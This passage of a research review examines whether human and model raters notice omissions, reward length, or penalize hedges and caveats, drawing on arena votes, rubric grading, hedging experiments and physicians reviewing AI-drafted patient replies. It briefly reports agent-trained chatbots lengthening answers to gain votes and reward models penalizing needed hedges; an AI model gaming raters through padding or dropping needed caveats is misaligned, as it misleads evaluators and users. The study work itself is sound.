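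In batch 1, assessors compared whole reports. The GLM-5 system did better than the GPT-5.6-Sol system on 13 of the 17 requests, although its average coverage was lower. Zendel and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of the difference on each request to see how large an average difference chance alone would produce. A difference as large as the one they observed would be rare if assessors had no real preference (p = 0.006).

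The systems' average coverage differed by only about 4 percentage points on vital facts and 7 on all listed facts, so the assessors did not necessarily prefer the less complete report on each of those 13 requests. On one request, about school safety, their preferences did conflict sharply with coverage. The GLM-5 report covered 25% of the vital facts and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6-Sol report covered 75% and won six, lost six and tied two.

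In batch 2, assessors listed the required facts from source documents before they compared any reports. This time they gave the higher rating to the GPT-5.6-Sol system, which covered more. But when Zendel and colleagues repeated their test request by request, the p-value was 0.110, too high to establish a preference in either direction. The result therefore doesn't show that writing the list made assessors notice omissions or care about them more.

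The requests also changed between the batches, and the gap in coverage of vital facts more than tripled, so assessors might have favored the fuller reports even without a list. One of the GLM-5 reports was also a technical failure. During a final review, the model had to add a citation to a 922-word draft, but it returned only the corrected sentence, and the system submitted those 21 words as the report. It covered none of the required facts and lost all eight of its comparisons, as it would have without a list. Excluding that request, the gap in vital facts shrinks from about 13 points to about 10, and the evidence for a reversal would presumably be weaker still.

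Readability may explain the batch 1 result. The GLM-5 reports averaged 22 words per sentence and the others 35. By a standard formula based on sentence and word length, the GLM-5 reports required about 16 years of schooling to read and the others about 22. The GLM-5 reports were also shorter on 15 of the 17 requests. Zendel and colleagues found no significant relationship between the strength of the preference and the difference in either readability or length. But 17 requests is a small sample for such a test, and the GLM-5 report was easier to read every time, so the data can't separate readability from other differences in style.

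The coverage figures in the table also have problems. People wrote the lists of facts, but a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, decided whether each report contained each fact, and it gave no credit for partial coverage. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found a strong correlation between automatic and manual scores across 21 requests and 45 sets of reports. But strongly correlated scores can still differ by a few points, and only a few points separated the two systems in batch 1. GPT-6.1 Sol also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the GPT-5.6-Sol reports, so it might be better at recognizing facts in their wording.

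The choice of list matters even more. The organizers also had software generate a list for the batch 2 requests. The GLM-5 system covered 28.8% of the vital facts on that list, and the GPT-5.6-Sol system covered 64.9%. The gap between the same two sets of reports is therefore 36 points on the software-generated list and 13 on the other.

The DM-Lab system had the lowest coverage of the three in both batches and also the lowest preference rating, which suggests that assessors do mark down large gaps. But its reports had other weaknesses. Irankhah and colleagues explain that their system put sentences in the order it selected them, which could produce a list of facts with weak transitions, so assessors may have disliked the writing more than the omissions.

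NIST could answer much of this question by giving the same reports to two randomly chosen groups of assessors and having only one group list the required facts first. If the lists changed which reports won, the difference could not come from the requests or the writing. To show whether assessors overlooked missing facts or noticed them but gave them little weight, assessors would also need to record which missing facts they had noticed before choosing a winner.

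## Does a preference for longer answers show that raters notice gaps?

People who compare two model answers usually pick the longer one. Longer answers tend to contain more, so raters may be rewarding completeness, which would suggest that they notice gaps. Or they may treat length as a sign of completeness and never check what an answer covers. Most of the evidence fits both explanations. The best-known experiment that varied length and content separately, from 2023, tested false statements, not omissions. In it, crowd workers preferred long answers with serious errors to short correct ones.

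### Four answers that separate length from content

Suppose that the daily limit is the only necessary fact an answer to the paracetamol question might lack. A researcher writes two answers of 30 words and two of 90. One answer of each length states the limit, and harmless filler makes up the rest of each answer.

Two hypothetical raters both start from 3 points. One judges content and adds a point if the answer states the limit, while the other judges length and adds a point if the answer has 90 words.

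| Comparison | Rater who checks content | Rater who goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Long complete or short incomplete | Long complete, 4 to 3 | Long complete, 4 to 3 |
| Short complete or long incomplete | Short complete, 4 to 3 | Long incomplete, 4 to 3 |
| Long complete or short complete | Tie, 4 each | Long complete, 4 to 3 |
| Long incomplete or short incomplete | Tie, 3 each | Long incomplete, 4 to 3 |
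| Long complete or long incomplete | Long complete, 4 to 3 | Tie, 4 each |
| Short complete or short incomplete | Short complete, 4 to 3 | Tie, 3 each |

A rater who goes by length and a rater who checks content agree only when the longer answer is complete and the shorter one isn't. This is probably the most common case in real data, so the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the longer answer is the only complete one in 90 of 100 pairs, and the shorter answer is the only complete one in the other 10. The rater who goes by length picks the longer answer 100 times, and the rater who checks content picks it 90 times without considering length.

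Real raters may both notice gaps and favor length. If including the limit adds one point to an answer's score and extra length adds half a point, a rater will choose a short complete answer over a long incomplete one, but will also choose a padded answer over an equally complete short one. Researchers therefore need to test length and content separately, with pairs of answers that differ in only one of them.

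Deleting a fact doesn't produce such a pair by itself, because it also shortens the answer. Version A of the paracetamol answer has 26 words, and version C, which lacks the limit, has 16. A rater who prefers longer answers will choose A without noticing that C lacks anything. In a deletion test with overall ratings, this rater would appear to notice omissions unless the researcher replaced the deleted words with filler.

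### What remains after controlling for length

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

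The preference seems weaker in larger collections of votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always picking the longer answer would match about 57% of human choices in two of them, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Some of the agent-trained chatbots often gave very short answers, which may explain part of the difference.

Leaderboard operators try to remove the effect of length by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. A language model's adjusted rating estimates how well it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. Arena.ai, the successor to Chatbot Arena, has shown adjusted ratings by default since May 2025.

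Huang and colleagues made the same adjustment. With formatting held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer, relative to its rival, had about 18% higher odds of winning. That estimate was compatible with no effect, but in a second round of voting the increase was 48% and clearly above zero. In the first round, the adjustment narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten chatbots from 365 rating points to 208. The worst stayed last, and chatbots with longer typical answers still tended to have higher ratings. The rank correlation between length and rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

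Between the two rounds, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below that of a reference model from NVIDIA to 35 points below. Another chatbot gained 98 points on the reference model although its answers stayed about the same length. The highest-rated chatbot cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed in first place. Voters therefore responded to more than length. Huang and colleagues think voters preferred complete and detailed answers, but nobody measured completeness.

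Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After adjusting for formatting, vocabulary, readability, sentence length and which models wrote the answers, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. The effect was larger among short answers (44.6%) than among long ones (6.3%).

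If raters reward completeness, their preference for longer answers should weaken as answers get longer, because an extra sentence is more likely to supply something necessary when the answer is short. But raters who judge by length might show the same pattern, if they stop caring about length once an answer looks long enough.

Zilinskas and colleagues warn that adjusting for length can remove information about quality, because it may treat some of the benefit of completeness as an effect of length.

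The adjustment can change a ranking drastically. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. To find out whether adjusted rankings are better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of performance, the correlation with the index was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking and 0.635 for the ranking with all the adjustments.

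If length only misled voters, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to the index. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the full adjustment also removed the influence of vocabulary and formatting, and because most tests of this kind check whether a final answer is right, not whether an explanation leaves something out.

### Making answers longer on purpose

Researchers can lengthen an answer and see whether people like it more, instead of adjusting for length afterwards. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for each feature. The correlation between the exaggerated feature and people's choices averaged −0.12 across the five features, so people leaned slightly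 against the exaggerated feature on average. For a reward model's choices, the correlation averaged +0.36.

People's reaction to length may differ from this average. The longer answers also added some information. In the paper's example, the original sentence lists three benefits of regular exercise, while the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who preferred the longer version might have liked the new details.

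Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, made a cleaner comparison, but with GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. They pasted the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. GPT-4 preferred the original. It also preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers do better mainly because they contain more information.

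Repeated text is easy to spot, so a judge that rejects it could still reward less obvious padding. And more information doesn't necessarily make an answer complete. An answer about paracetamol could describe the drug's history, chemistry and brand names and still leave out the maximum daily dose.

Researchers can also look only at pairs in which the preferred model's text isn't longer. *SAGA* (2026) did this in a test of a new training method for Nordic language models. Native speakers of Icelandic preferred the newly trained model's text in 78% of judgments, excluding ties. The figure was 77% in the 19 pairs where its text wasn't longer, so length probably didn't explain the preference. The texts were continuations averaging about 16 words, not answers to questions, so they had no required facts to cover. By contrast, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that length was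 associated with about two thirds of lawyers' preference for the better version of long legal documents.

### Long answers with errors against short correct ones

Comparing a short good answer with a long flawed one best separates the two explanations. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) included this comparison, with false statements as the flaw. It used 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question, in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. One kind was correct, three had factual errors, and two had spelling or grammar mistakes. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Wu and Aji checked every answer and edited those that didn't fit the plan.

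They then paired every version with every other, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Together, 377 crowd workers in the United States judged all of them. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but didn't specialize in the questions' subjects.

The results are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every version starts at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

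| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 970 | 1,162 | 1,029 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,002 | 1,137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 952 | 1,024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 941 | 1,138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 921 | 1,108 | 855 |

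Crowd workers' judgments gave long answers with several major errors an Elo rating of 1,025 and short correct answers a rating of 970. By the Elo formula, they would choose the long, wrong answer about 58% of the time. Experts' judgments gave the long answers 892 and the short ones 1,029, so they would choose the short correct answer about 69% of the time. On this comparison, the crowd workers behaved more like the imaginary rater who goes by length, and the experts more like the one who checks content.

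Wu and Aji also had people rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Length affected crowd workers' accuracy ratings far more than major errors did. They gave short correct answers 963, short answers with several major errors 955, and long correct answers 1,056, although neither correct version contained a factual error. Experts gave the short correct answers 1,040 for accuracy and the short answers with major errors 787.

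It is less clear whether experts or crowd workers liked length more. Wu and Aji report that experts showed the least bias toward longer texts of all their judges, including the language models GPT-4 and Claude. Yet the average gap between the long and short versions in the table is 154 points for experts and 93 for crowd workers. Both can be true, because experts often preferred a short correct answer to a long one with errors, but preferred the long version when both had the same kind of fault. For helpfulness, experts rated long correct answers 229 points above short correct ones, compared with 62 points for crowd workers. The experts' ratings are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

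The experiment is weaker evidence about whether raters notice omissions. The 50-word answers probably left out things that the 100-word answers included, but nobody recorded what, or whether a good answer needed it. The experts may have preferred long correct answers because they noticed those gaps, or because they associate detail with helpfulness. Wu and Aji call the preference for longer text a bias, but also point out that the judging criteria included level of detail. If the short answers were incomplete, preferring the long ones was reasonable.

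### When longer answers cover more of what was required

A list of required content makes it easier to see where longer answers gain points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, usually against an official answer, a list of criteria, or both.

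Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. But Sonnet's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's, and the two models' mean scores were almost equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. At high effort, Luna averaged 234 characters and outscored Sonnet, which averaged 538, by 0.055. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, answers that meet more of the criteria tend to be longer. A model that usually takes more words to make the same points does not score higher for it.

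This shows how a strong correlation with length can arise even if judges don't reward length itself, but it doesn't prove that these judges ignored length. Sonnet's answers might have covered slightly less and received a small bonus for looking thorough, which would also make the averages equal. To rule this out, someone would need to measure coverage independently of the judges' scores.

The two results are also hard to reconcile. If Sonnet's three answers to a question were all longer than Luna's three but ranked no higher on average, the correlation between length and score on that question could be at most about 0.48. The medians were 0.60 and above, which suggests that Sonnet did better on many questions and much worse on a few, that the two models' lengths overlapped more than the averages imply, or that the calculation included a blank answer sheet that Lin used as a check.

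*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that language models judging medical answers did favor longer ones. On one set of questions, answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and its position in the order. The longer answers may have covered more here too. Neither study used human graders, and people who rate chatbot answers rarely have an official answer to compare them with.

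### A longer answer can reveal what a shorter one lacks

Even if raters reward content and not length, they may not notice gaps without help. In a pairwise comparison, the more complete answer states the fact that the other one lacks. Someone who has just read that eight tablets is the daily maximum can easily see that the other answer doesn't mention a maximum. If both answers leave it out, or if the rater sees only one answer, nothing on the page reveals the gap. Votes for longer answers therefore can't show how often raters notice omissions in a single answer. They also can't show how much weight raters give to an omission they notice, because nobody knows which voters noticed one.

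Length is also a poor guide to how much an omission matters. The daily limit takes up only ten words of version A. A rater who goes by length would prefer an answer with two extra sentences about how the drug works, even if that answer left out the limit.

Researchers could adapt Wu and Aji's design to test omissions directly. They would omit one necessary fact instead of introducing factual errors, and use filler to keep every answer at 50 or 100 words. Raters would score some answers alone and compare others in pairs, including pairs in which both answers lack the same fact. They would list anything missing before giving a score.

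## Do raters notice when a caveat is missing?

Most of the evidence about raters and caveats concerns whether raters mark answers down for expressing uncertainty, and it is mixed. Less of it concerns whether raters notice when an answer lacks a caveat it needed. On that question, researchers have shown people answers with and without expressions of uncertainty, but they measured trust and reliance, not ratings of quality. People in those experiments usually took an answer that expressed no doubt to be reliable, even when it was wrong.

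The two claims also concern different kinds of text. A hedge is a phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" or "it may be". Some caveats are hedges, but many are not. The daily limit in the paracetamol answer is a caveat, but it contains no hedging words, so software that counts hedges would not count it. A rater's attitude to hedges therefore doesn't determine whether they would welcome the limit or notice that it was missing.

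### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

The claim that raters penalize uncertainty rests largely on *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). They compiled 76 expressions of certainty, such as "undoubtedly", and 105 of uncertainty from answers by GPT, LLaMA 2 and Claude models. They then labeled texts in four public comparison datasets, in which each pair has a chosen text and a rejected one.

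| Share of texts with | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| An expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| An expression of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Expressions of uncertainty and of certainty were both significantly more common in the texts raters rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. Hosking and colleagues, by contrast, found that raters gave higher scores to more assertive answers.

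Hedges were only about 12% more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, and expressions of certainty were only about 8% more common. If raters mildly disliked any remark about the writer's confidence, that would explain most of this. Only the direct comparison between hedged and certain texts suggests that they dislike hedges in particular.

Some hedged texts may also have been poor answers. Common hedges on the list, such as "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", often replace an answer instead of qualifying one. A rater who rejects such a text may just want the information. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its name indicates, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

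Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They used 183 questions and answers about capital cities, with 30 common phrasings. The average reward was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for replies that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged replies.

A negative reward has no special meaning, because only the difference between two rewards determines which answer wins. Hedged replies scored 5.9 points below plain ones. But replies that expressed certainty ("I'm certain") also scored 3.2 points below plain ones, so more than half of the apparent penalty for hedging was not specific to hedging.

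### From hedges to useful caveats

A language model trained on rewards that penalize hedging will tend to hedge less. It will tend to drop the hedges readers need along with the rest, unless the reward model penalizes the needed ones less.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models make this distinction, using the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones. They inserted "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Doubt is justified when the answer is wrong, so a good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it. All five models scored it lower. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

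Neither test shows that the penalty extends to caveats in general. Both put a stock phrase in front of a short factual answer, and neither included a caveat with content of its own, such as a dose limit, an exception or a side effect. A reward model might give a higher score to the paracetamol answer that states the daily limit, because it contains more information. The scores also don't show what raters noticed. If hedges tend to appear in poor answers, a reward model can learn to penalize them even though no rater objected to a hedge.

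### Preferred answers with more hedges

More recently, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite pattern in VLFeedback, a collection of answers to questions about images. They kept only pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15%, to limit the effect of length. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

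The ratings behind these preferences came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, so they are not evidence about human raters. The ratio also overstates how many more of the preferred answers contained hedges. At least one hedge appeared in 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones, so much of the difference came from preferred answers that contained more than one hedge. About a third of the counted hedges were forms of "suggest" or "indicate", which often introduce an extra inference, as in "suggesting that it is winter". GPT-4V may have rated these answers higher for the inference rather than the hedge. Without those words, the ratio is still 1.44.

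Liang and colleagues also edited 96 answers by adding hedges, a stock opening and a filler sentence, without changing the claims about the image. Three newer models scored the edited answers an average of 0.17 to 0.20 points higher, up from a little over 2. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward a certain style. But the three models had flagged 56 to 64% of the original answers as describing things that were not in the image. When an answer is that likely to be wrong, "there appears to be a dog" is arguably more accurate than "there is a dog" and deserves a higher score. The opening and the filler may also account for some of the increase.

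Training on preferences can make a model hedge more as well as less. After Liang and colleagues trained an image-reading model on preferences from a language model, the image-reading model produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Many of the expressions that Zhou and colleagues counted cast doubt on a whole answer, while "appears to be" qualifies one detail. Raters may dislike the first kind and tolerate the second, but neither study compared the two kinds on the same answers.

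### Qualifiers that disappear from summaries

Language models often leave out caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, which can result when a summary omits details that limit a finding. Even when prompted for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization as summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

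This is evidence that caveats go missing, but not that readers fail to notice. Readers without the original would have little chance of noticing, because "the drug reduced pain" looks as complete as "the drug reduced pain in adults under 60 over four weeks".

### Answers with and without a hedge

In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people each saw 106 questions about capital cities. For each question, they saw only the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on 9.5% of replies that hedged, 89.4% of replies that expressed certainty, and 86.3% of replies that did neither. People treated a reply without a hedge almost like one that expressed certainty. But they never saw the answers, so they could not have noticed that a needed hedge was missing.

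*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used complete answers and varied only the hedge. Its 404 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. One group saw no hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Participants could follow links and search the internet.

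| Measure | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's unclear, but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

On these measures, only the "I'm not sure" group differed significantly from the group that saw no hedges. People who saw no hedges agreed with the system about 81% of the time, although it was right only half the time. They also did worse than a fourth group, which had no AI answers and got 74.2% right. They evidently did not make up for the missing warnings by being more cautious themselves.

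First-person hedges restored most of the lost accuracy, but they also made people less willing to use the system. If raters react the same way, they will prefer the version of an answer without the hedge, even though it helps people less. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the quality of individual answers.

Randomly placed hedges probably helped because participants had other sources to consult. In the "I'm not sure" group, participants searched the internet for 34% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. But their accuracy was similar, at 75.7% on questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% on the others, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful on all the questions.

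Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. In one experiment, 179 participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with each step in stated certainty. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models wrote a new explanation for each level of certainty and often added reasons for their doubt, so the versions differed in more than the hedge.

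The same researchers also tested ordinary explanations, with no instruction about certainty, on 122 other people. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, these participants would have had more confidence in the right one only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' uncertainty that the explanations did not convey and readers could not supply themselves.

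Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the first experiment using only the responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this subset. Participants also had to choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and the matching did not make those choices more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is right, and most of these participants lacked specialist knowledge.

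A small survey provides very weak evidence that people may not notice when a disclaimer is missing. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a stock disclaimer such as "This is general information, not medical advice". Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 (no influence) to 5 (very strong influence). The average was 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one, depending on its position and whether it was bold. The effect of placement was not statistically significant. But the question implied that there was a disclaimer, and each person read about ten texts, so some may have been thinking of a disclaimer on another text.

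### Are raters right to dislike caveats?

Many caveats deserve a low rating. Someone who asks about a headache learns little from being told that the writer is an AI system or that everyone is different. If most hedges in rated answers are of this kind, raters are right to prefer answers with fewer of them, and training that removes them improves the model. The counts from Zhou and colleagues can't rule this out, because they don't show which hedges a reader needed.

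A study could separate needed caveats from empty ones by pairing the same answers with different requests. One version of the paracetamol answer would tell people with liver disease to ask a pharmacist about a lower dose, and another would replace that sentence with filler of equal length. Some raters would see a request from a person who mentions having liver disease, and others a request from a person who mentions having a healthy liver. Pharmacists would confirm in advance that only the first person needs the warning.

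If raters simply dislike caveats, the warning will lower the score for both requests. If they judge what the reader needs, it will raise the score for the person with liver disease and lower it or leave it unchanged for the healthy person. If it doesn't change either score, raters may have overlooked the missing warning or given it little weight. Asking another group to list anything missing before they score would help separate these explanations. Complaints about a missing liver warning for the healthy person would count as false alarms.

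Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, also compared well-placed and poorly placed hedges, but measured acceptance rather than ratings. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place, then judged whether the system had chosen the right piece and said what they would do next. In three of the five groups, the system's message described the chosen piece precisely but the board stayed hidden. The first of these groups saw no hedges. For the second, researchers who knew the right answers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. For the third, hedges appeared when the system's own measure of uncertainty was high, but that measure was a poor guide to which moves were wrong.

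| Hedges in the message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| On about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Where the system's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points and of correct moves by only 5. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of correct moves by more than 18. Each group had only 42 people, but the results suggest that readers respond to a hedge without being able to tell whether it is justified. A rater who has learned that a model's hedges mean little would have a good reason to ignore or dislike them.

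A fourth group in the same experiment saw the system's original messages, which were often vague about which piece it had placed and sometimes only repeated the instruction. These participants could have asked the system to explain or verify its choice, but they accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves and 79.0% of the correct ones.

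## Do experts notice and weigh omissions better?

Experts have knowledge that most raters lack. A physician can notice that version C of the paracetamol answer omits the daily limit because they already know there is one. But in three studies that planted or labeled omissions, physicians and radiologists working without help failed to find or correct about 40 to 70% of them on average. None of these studies tested non-experts on the same omissions, so they don't show how much expertise helps.

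There is less evidence about how heavily experts weigh omissions. They mention completeness as a reason for their choices more often than crowd workers do, but the samples are small and the two groups judged different answers. Experts also disagree about what an answer should have included, so a low detection rate can partly reflect that disagreement.

### Replies to patients with planted flaws

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review AI-written replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before sending. It was a simulation, so no patient received a reply. Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious flaw. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flaw, and only one physician dealt with all four. Medical Economics'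 *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the flaws:

| Flaw in the draft | Type | Physicians who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in the name of a medication | Commission error | At least 13 of 20 |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Commission error | At least 13 of 20 |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | At least 13 of 20 |
| No recognition of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in a child | Omission | 15 of 20 |

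On the published average, physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, or about 53 of the 80 chances to correct one (20 physicians times four drafts). If at least 13 physicians missed each flaw, the total is at least 52, so the counts for the other three drafts must be close to 13. The two accounts don't quite agree, because 15 misses on the ketoacidosis draft and 13 on each of the others would make 54 rather than 53. Partial corrections may have been counted differently in each account.

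By those figures, physicians missed the omissions 70% of the time and the commission errors 65% of the time. The gap should be larger if people find it especially hard to notice what is absent.

Four drafts are too few to rule that out, though. Even if all 80 decisions were independent, the true miss rate for omissions could be anywhere from about 16 percentage points lower than the rate for errors to about 26 points higher. With only two flaws of each type, the result also depends heavily on which flaws the researchers picked. Replacing the typo with a blatantly wrong dose, or using a subtler omission, might have produced a large gap between the two types.

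The omissions were also more dangerous than at least one of the errors. A child with untreated ketoacidosis can die, while a pharmacist might catch a misspelled drug name. Physicians train to look for emergencies, yet they didn't catch the omissions more often. This could mean that omissions are harder to notice after all, and that the greater danger offset that difficulty. On the other hand, a physician had to infer the emergency from a description of symptoms, which takes more thought than reading a name correctly.

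The ketoacidosis draft also combined an omission with a misleading suggestion. It left out the warning, and its general advice about stomach viruses pointed the parent toward a wrong explanation. A physician could have caught the problem by disagreeing with that advice, without noticing the missing warning.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites simulation studies to support the opposite view, that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because clinicians have to recognize what is absent.

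The physicians' results may also mix noticing a flaw with judging it important enough to fix, because Biro and colleagues counted corrections. A physician who noticed the outdated vaccination guidance but thought it close enough would count as having missed it, as would one who didn't know the guidance had changed. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft without any edits. At least 65% missed each flaw, so for each draft at least four of the 20 physicians changed something but left the flaw in.

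The physicians corrected about a third of the flaws, close to the 27% that OpenAI's labelers found when working alone. But the labelers were searching for faults deliberately hidden in summaries of long passages, while the physicians were answering short messages and had no particular reason to expect a flaw. Most of the drafts were sound, and in a survey afterwards 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Expert raters whose only task is to criticize answers might be more alert. Neither account includes a false-alarm rate, which would be how often physicians made needless changes to the 14 sound drafts.

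### Clinicians searching for omissions

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, told clinicians to look for omissions. CARE is software that checks AI-written medical summaries. It flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support, and source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries alongside the source, which was either a patient conversation or hospital notes. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. They saw the software's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

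| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Clinician 1 | 70% | 71% |
| Clinician 2 | 63% | 76% |
| Clinician 3 | 20% | 33% |
| Omissions highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Fox and colleagues cite 50.4% as the share of omissions that clinicians find with the source beside them, and the table confirms that this figure is for clinicians working without software flags. The 79.0% figure counts every omission that the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag, so it isn't a detection rate for clinicians. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by only about 10 points with flags, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

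Individual results also varied widely around the 50.4% average. Without help, one clinician found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%. Because there were only three readers, who all co-wrote the paper, the average is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

Even 50.4% may overstate how well the clinicians noticed omissions. Without flags, they highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those matched an omission in the answer key. The average source was probably 80 to 90 sentences long, judging by the review times and the usual length of these documents. Someone who highlighted 33 of those sentences at random would find around 40% of the omissions.

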